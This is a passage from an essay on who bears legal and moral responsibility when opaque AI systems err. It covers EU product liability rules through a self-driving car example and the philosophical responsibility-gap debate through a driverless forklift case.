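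The man may not need to know why. He can argue that people may expect a self-driving car to recognise a pedestrian with luggage, much as the plaintiffs in the Tesla case relied on what consumers expected. If the court is not persuaded, it must still presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The carmaker fails to disclose relevant evidence as the directive requires.
- The man shows that the car breached a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against this kind of harm.
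- He shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.
- He faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect despite the disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, and he shows that a defect is likely.

Hitting a visible pedestrian on a clear street looks like an obvious malfunction. The carmaker could reply that the brakes, sensors and computer all worked, and that an occasional wrong label is a known limit of perception models. The court might then consider the last situation. The network's opacity could establish the difficulty of proof, and the expert's reruns could show that a defect is likely. According to the directive's preamble, a person suing over an AI system need not explain the system's characteristics to establish this difficulty.

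He also has to show that the defect caused his injury. The court presumes this if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, and a broken hip is a typical injury when a car fails to recognise pedestrians. He can also point out that the car detected him at 40 metres and would have needed about 16 metres to stop, assuming half a second's delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared.

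The carmaker can rebut every presumption. Suppose its recordings show that the man stepped out from behind a parked van when the car was 8 metres away. The wrong label would then have made little difference, because even with the correct one the car would have covered 6 metres before braking and would still have hit him at about 39 kilometres an hour.

| Step | What the injured man must show | How the carmaker can respond |
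|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible | The request is excessive, or trade secrets need protection |
| Defect | The car was less safe than people may expect, or a presumption applies | The car was as safe as people may expect |
| Causation | The defect caused the injury, or a presumption applies | The car would have hit him anyway |
| Exemption | Nothing | Nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |

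For the last of these responses, the carmaker itself would have to prove that no one could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when it put the car on the market or while it still controlled the software. Being unable to explain the defect would not be enough. Here, the carmaker could have found the problem by testing the car on people with suitcases. The exemption would be more plausible for a rare combination of lighting, clothing and movement that no practical test could be expected to include.

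The carmaker is also liable for defects that a software update introduces after the sale, as long as the software remains under its control. The same applies to defects caused by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

Suppose the man's losses are €200,000, and the van's driver, who had parked illegally, was half to blame. The carmaker still owes the man the full amount, and national law determines whether it can recover part of that sum from the driver. In the Florida case, by contrast, Tesla owed only its own share of the compensatory damages. A European court may reduce the award if the man was also at fault, for example because he crossed without looking.

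### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or private data, so CK could not use it to claim compensation for losing a phone contract. It also generally does not cover claims against organisations that use someone else's software carelessly, such as a hospital that installs a sepsis model without validating it. But a hospital that develops such software for its own use can count as the manufacturer.

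In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes it as a set of common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof when an AI system causes damage. The directive would have allowed courts, in certain cases, to presume that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. This presumption would have helped a patient who could prove that a hospital had broken a duty but not how the breach had affected a neural network's prediction.

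In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Such claims still depend on national law, so patients with the same injury may have to prove different things in different countries.

### Objections from both sides

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. They generally cannot make the rules stricter or more lenient. But they can deny manufacturers the exemption for undiscoverable defects, either by keeping an existing measure or by introducing one for specific products in the public interest. If nobody could have discovered the defect, whether the man with the suitcase wins could therefore depend on the country.

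The effect of the presumptions may also vary between countries, because standards of proof differ. German judges must normally be fully convinced of a fact, so a rule that requires a defect only to be likely could help claimants there greatly. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the rule would change less there.

The directive's requirements may still be too demanding for claimants. They need some evidence before they can get the log, and they may have to pay an expert to analyse it. They can also demand only evidence the defendant has. The AI Act lets companies delete some logs after six months, while an injured person usually has three years to sue. A carmaker that recorded little, or deleted its recordings early, may be able to say it disclosed everything it had. This could reward poor record-keeping, unless courts treat missing records as part of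 the difficulty of proving a defect.

Manufacturers can object that the directive does not define "excessive difficulties". Almost any claim about a neural network involves technical complexity, so courts might apply the presumption routinely. A company could then have to disprove a defect in a model that its own engineers cannot explain. National law also cannot cap the compensation.

A carmaker can rebut the presumption with tests and recordings, without explaining any of the network's weights, as the example of the parked van shows. This weakens the manufacturers' objection about engineers, although the uncertainty about the presumption remains. The carmaker also chose to sell the model and is better placed than a pedestrian to test it. The requirement that a defect be likely protects the carmaker from claims based on complexity alone, provided courts take that requirement seriously.

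Lawyers will be able to follow how courts interpret these terms, because member states must publish final judgments from their appeal and highest courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database. The Commission must also evaluate the directive by 9 December 2030. There may be few appeal judgments about self-driving cars by then, since the new rules do not apply to cars sold before December 2026.

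## Whether an error nobody can explain leaves anyone responsible

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a carmaker can owe compensation for harm caused by a wrong label even if nobody was careless and nobody can explain why the network produced it. Owing compensation is different from deserving blame, and the argument for a responsibility gap is that nobody deserves blame for such an error.

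The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's paper of that name (2004). He starts from the usual division of responsibility, in which the operator is responsible for what a machine does as long as it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. The manufacturer transfers control to the operator by explaining in the manual what to expect. This no longer works for a machine that learns, because the manufacturer cannot describe in advance everything the machine will do.

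One of his examples is a lift system that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since the sale, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented the delay.

### The argument and what its premises depend on

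Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, and asks whom a court should try for the crime. His argument and Matthias's can be combined as follows:

1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
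2. The makers of a learning machine lack this control and foresight for any particular output.
3. The machine's users lack them too.
4. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
5. Therefore, when a particular output causes harm, nobody is responsible.

| Premise | Reason for it | What the reason depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blaming people for what they could not control is unfair | A general view of responsibility |
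| 2 (makers) | Nobody can inspect a trained network for errors (Matthias) | Opacity |
| 2 (makers) | The machine keeps changing after the sale (Matthias) | Unpredictability |
| 3 (users) | The machine works too fast for people to supervise it (Matthias) | Speed |
| 2 and 3 | The machine makes its own choices (Sparrow) | Autonomy |
| 4 | Nobody can punish a machine, because it cannot suffer (Sparrow) | What machines are like |

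A model can be opaque without being unpredictable. Anyone who runs a perception model with fixed weights on a scene can see which label it gives without knowing why. A die, by contrast, is unpredictable even though people understand how it works. Matthias's point about machines that change after the sale does not apply to a model that does not learn while in use. But its makers still can't find errors by reading its weights, or test it on every scene it will meet.

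Sparrow thinks autonomy requires more than unpredictability. An artillery shell may also land in the wrong place, and the officer who ordered the shot is responsible because she accepted that risk. He thinks this changes only when a weapon really chooses its own targets, for its own reasons. He compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who is not fully under his commander's control but is too young to be responsible for what he does. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because someone must be responsible for every death in war.

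He accepts that the weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery. A model that labels a shape as a tank has no aims of its own either, so his argument hardly applies to it. His example of a pilot who fires because a display wrongly marked an aircraft as hostile is closer to such a model. If the pilot had no time to check, blaming him seems unfair, but whoever decided to give him that display had months to test it.

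### Foreseeing errors without foreseeing which ones

A common objection to premises 2 and 3 is that people can foresee that a system will make errors even if they cannot foresee any particular error. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, attribute this view to the philosophers Himmelreich and Johnson. On this view, a company that deploys a system it knows to be unpredictable is responsible for the resulting harm because it could have chosen not to use the system.

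Suppose a model fails to recognise one pedestrian in 100,000, and a fleet of cars meets 300,000 pedestrians a year. The company should expect about three failures a year. If the failures are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Matthias anticipates this objection in a footnote, where he says that a statistic about how often a machine works well does not guarantee against errors and so does not help settle who is responsible. He is right that nobody can tell from the 95% figure which pedestrian to protect, but blame doesn't usually require such detailed foresight. Someone who throws bricks from a roof into a busy street is to blame for an injury even if they didn't know whom a brick would hit.

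Throwing bricks has no benefit, though, and a self-driving fleet may have a large one. If human drivers would have failed to see nine of the same pedestrians, the company has prevented six failures and is hard to blame for the other three. Vallor and Vierkant report that defenders of the gap make this point, arguing that refusing to use any unpredictable system would mean giving up those that make people safer.

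Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that such cases can leave nobody to blame, but do not think this is a moral problem. Bridges sometimes collapse although their engineers took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts this. Simpson and Müller would allow a system if it reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as low as possible, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that this argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but lawyers are still debating what it means for a learning system. The criticism is fair, although some failures of care are obvious without an agreed standard.

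### When ignorance is no excuse

Premise 1 needs a qualification. *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains that lack of control does not excuse people if it results from recklessness, nor does ignorance if it results from negligence. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. If she had skipped the checks for years, not knowing about the loose wheel would be her own fault.

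For a perception model, the equivalent of checking the wheel is testing the model on the kinds of people and scenes it will process. A developer who never tested on wheelchair users can't excuse a failure to recognise one by saying that nobody can read the weights, because testing doesn't require reading them. If anything, opacity increases the duty to test, because engineers can look for faults in ordinary software by reading it as well as running it, but with a large network they depend mostly on running it.

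Sparrow agrees that negligent programmers are responsible, but he thinks responsibility passes to the buyer if the makers have clearly disclosed that the system may attack the wrong targets. That seems right only if the disclosure is specific enough to act on. A buyer who is told that the system "misses one in five people in wheelchairs" knows where not to use it, but learns almost nothing from a warning that it "may make errors".

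No developer can test every combination of clothing, posture and lighting, but after an accident the missing test looks obvious, which makes negligence easy to find. Judging fairly means asking whether a careful developer would have thought of that test beforehand. Sometimes the answer will be no, and then nobody was negligent.

### Accepting responsibility without fault

Someone can also agree in advance to be responsible. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever a military robot does. This gives victims someone to hold responsible, and the person's consent removes some of the unfairness that worries Sparrow. But a general who signs such an agreement gains no control over the robot, so she could deserve blame mainly for deciding to sign.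 The agreement could also protect an engineer who skipped a test, if everyone is satisfied once the general takes the blame.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2025) argues that people can be responsible without being at fault, even if they never agreed to take responsibility. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be appalling if he said that the accident had nothing to do with him. The child's parents can demand that he explain what happened, show that he took care, and acknowledge his part in it.

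Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It applies to anyone who caused a kind of harm they had a duty to guard against, even if they fulfilled the duty. It differs from strict liability in law, under which a person may have to pay or face punishment however careful they were. Someone who is only answerable can avoid blame by showing that they took proper care.

Kiener applies this to a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol designed the software, which speeds the car up when the road looks clear, and it mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet roads. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener concludes that Carol and Dan are both answerable, and so is everyone else who contributed, however small their part. On his view, there is an abundance of responsibility, and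 the difficulty is how to deal with it.

People can answer for an error without explaining in detail what went wrong. Carol can say what she tested and why she thought the software was safe without knowing why the network misread the fog, so Kiener's proposal suits opaque models. But if Matthias's conclusion is that nobody deserves blame, the proposal does not refute it, because Kiener is describing a different kind of responsibility. A victim's family may also get explanations from twenty people and still feel that nobody has taken responsibility.

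Legal liability has a similar limit. Vallor and Vierkant imagine an autonomous vehicle that drives through a crowded homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam. They think fining the company without blaming anyone in particular would not satisfy the victims or restore public trust.

### Four kinds of gap, or none

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has treated several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps:

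| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | A road crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | A doctor who cannot explain her diagnosis to a patient |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A government that relies on a private company's AI |
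| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to act on it | Managers who look only at the technical benefits of AI |

Matthias's argument is about culpability, but opacity contributes more directly to the gap in moral accountability, since a doctor who relies on a network may not be able to say why it classified a scan as cancer. Secrecy alone can cause a gap in public accountability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's research on welfare systems in some US states, where private contractors could not or would not say why their software had failed. A gap in active responsibility doesn't require opacity, because managers can ignore the harm done by a simple formula as easily as the harm done by an opaque model.

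Closing one gap may leave another open. Punishing a hospital manager would not help the doctor explain the diagnosis, and a faithful explanation might show that nobody was to blame.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument in two cases. If responsibility can be traced to people, there is no gap. If it can't, and the machine can't sensibly be blamed either, then it is a mistake to demand someone to blame, so there is still no gap.

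The first half of this argument is convincing, but the second half mostly describes the same problem in different terms. Matthias also thinks that nobody can fairly be blamed in such cases. He calls this a gap because it conflicts with people's sense of justice, while Tigard thinks that sense of justice is mistaken here. Tigard's answer would be right for a death by lightning. It is less satisfying for a machine that a company built, tested and sold for profit, because people reasonably expect more of a company than of a natural event.

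Tigard also points out that people already hold one another accountable for the unpredictable behaviour of things that can't be responsible, such as dogs that bite. An owner who did not expect the first bite can still have a duty to keep the dog on a lead afterwards.

Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, argue that the debate over these gaps repeats an older one about responsibility itself. On one view, whether someone is responsible is a fact about that person, for example about their control, and blame is appropriate only if it fits this fact. The other view, associated with the philosopher Peter Strawson, starts with how people actually hold one another responsible, including feelings such as resentment and gratitude. The first view makes a gap easy to find, because it is enough to show that everyone lacked control. The second leaves more room to change how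 people hold one another responsible. Oimann and Tollon conclude that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility and not in the technology. This explains why the two sides often agree about what happened and still disagree about whether there is a gap, but it doesn't settle which view a victim's family should take.

### The problem of many hands

The first obstacle to accountability that Nissenbaum described in 1996 is the problem of many hands, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) defines as the difficulty of attributing moral responsibility for an outcome that several people caused. One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Engineers could read its software, but programming errors, poor testing and missing hardware safeguards all contributed to the overdoses, and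 no single person caused all three.

Many hands and opacity can each occur without the other. A student working alone may collect the data, train a network and use it, yet be unable to explain its errors. If 200 engineers write a long set of readable rules, they can explain an error completely, but each can still say that their own part was too small to deserve much blame.

The problem of many hands and the problem of opacity also need different remedies. Recording who approved each decision helps with many hands, as does making one person responsible for the final release, but neither explains why a network gave a wrong label. Rerunning the network on altered scenes might help explain the label, but it would not show who should have noticed the problem.

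A self-driving car can have both problems. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a case involving a carmaker, two software companies, a driver, several public agencies and the other drivers whose data trained the system. If nobody can tell which data led to an error, each supplier can blame the others. The driver is easier to identify, which is one reason she may become the moral crumple zone.

*Care ethics and the transformation of care* warns that responsibility spread across a network of people becomes nobody's particular concern. Kiener's view helps because it gives the person harmed a right to an answer from each contributor. But she can hardly use that right if she cannot find out who the contributors are.

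### The double-standard objection

Critics of the gap argument point out that human judgement is opaque too. Vallor and Vierkant review psychological research suggesting that hunger, tiredness and unconscious stereotypes influence people's decisions without their noticing, and that people may sincerely give reasons that had little to do with the decision. Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that some of these findings are disputed, and it is unclear how much the effects matter outside the laboratory. But if poor self-knowledge and limited control were enough to remove responsibility, people would rarely be responsible for anything. Vallor and Vierkant conclude that opacity and lack of control are not what makes AI a special problem.

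Matthias had noticed the similarity himself. In another footnote he says that exams and psychological tests exist because nobody can look into another person's head.

The usual reply is that society has ways to deal with people whose reasoning is opaque. A 2023 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog compares a loan adviser with a computer system. An applicant can ask the adviser for reasons and, if the reasons are poor, complain to a supervisor or a regulator. Employers can train the adviser and dismiss her if she keeps making bad decisions.

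Some of these three ways of dealing with people separate them from machines better than others. Questioning is less reliable than it seems, because the adviser may not know her real reasons. Her answer is still useful, since it commits her to a rule. If she says she refused one applicant because of a late payment, others can ask why she approved someone with two. Engineers can also probe a network by rerunning it thousands of times with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a radiologist, because she cannot reread a scan as if for the first time.

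Training can correct both people and neural networks, and a company can correct every copy of a network at once. But the copies also share their errors, so a flawed model can harm applicants at every branch on the same day, whereas a prejudiced adviser harms only her own clients. This is a good reason to require more testing of machines than of individual people.

Vallor and Vierkant argue that holding people responsible works because they are vulnerable to one another. An adviser can feel ashamed in front of an applicant she wronged, and wanting to avoid that shame makes her more careful. Software has no such feelings, and the people behind it often never meet those it harms. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap. Understanding how the software works would not close the gap, but requiring a senior manager to meet the victims and answer their questions might help.

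The double-standard objection therefore refutes the claim that opacity alone leaves nobody responsible, but it is weaker as a reason to ask no more of machines than of people. Because shame and the fear of dismissal cannot make a system more careful, its developers and users have to make up for their absence with testing and supervision. These measures could include training operators in practical judgement, as Wood and Rebera proposed in 2026.

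### One wrong label and three parties

An invented accident illustrates the premises. A cold store uses driverless forklifts that classify whatever is in front of them. A worker kneels to pick up a dropped scanner, and a forklift labels him "pallet, 0.97", drives up to lift him and breaks his leg. The developer runs the recording through the model again and gets the same label. The label changes if the engineers remove a shadow or turn the man slightly in the recording. It also changes after many edits that seem irrelevant, and nobody can work out why.

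The developer had tested the model on 200,000 encounters with people, some of them kneeling, and it had missed 20, or one in 10,000. The developer told its customers the miss rate and advised them to keep people and forklifts in separate aisles. The deployer, which runs the cold store, let people and forklifts share aisles because separating them would have slowed deliveries. Its forklifts met workers about 1,000 times a day. The operator was watching eight forklifts on a screen and could stop any of them.

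| Party | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The average error rate, but not that this scene would cause an error | Run more tests, though it had no particular reason to try this scene |
| Deployer | The error rate and the number of encounters, so that it should expect one missed person about every ten days | Separate people from forklifts |
| Operator | The labels on her screen | Stop the forklift within 1.5 seconds, if she had been looking at the right one |

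Premise 2 is roughly true of the developer. The developer could not have foreseen this label, had tested carefully and had warned its customers. It has to answer for its part, in Kiener's sense, but deserves little blame. It would deserve more if its tests had included no kneeling people, since people in warehouses often kneel.

Premise 3 is true of the operator, who had almost no chance to prevent the accident, but false of the deployer. The deployer could not have predicted which worker a forklift would fail to recognise, but it controlled whether a failure could hurt anyone and had been told how often to expect one. It deserves most of the blame, even though nobody can explain the label. Premise 4 is true, since punishing the forklift would be pointless, but the conclusion does not follow if another premise is false.

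Now suppose the deployer had separated the aisles with a locked gate, and the worker got through because the lock broke despite regular checks. Everyone took reasonable care, so nobody deserves blame, and this is a real gap in culpability. The worker may still get compensation, because the law can make the developer pay even without fault, and in the EU a court might presume that the forklift was defective. He is in much the same position as someone injured when a well-maintained wheel comes off.

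After the accident, though, the developer has a recording of a scene that its model gets wrong, and the same model runs in every forklift it has sold. The developer can warn its other customers, or add a sensor that stops the forklift for anything in its way, without understanding the error. If it does neither and another kneeling worker is hurt, it can no longer say that it could not have foreseen the second accident.
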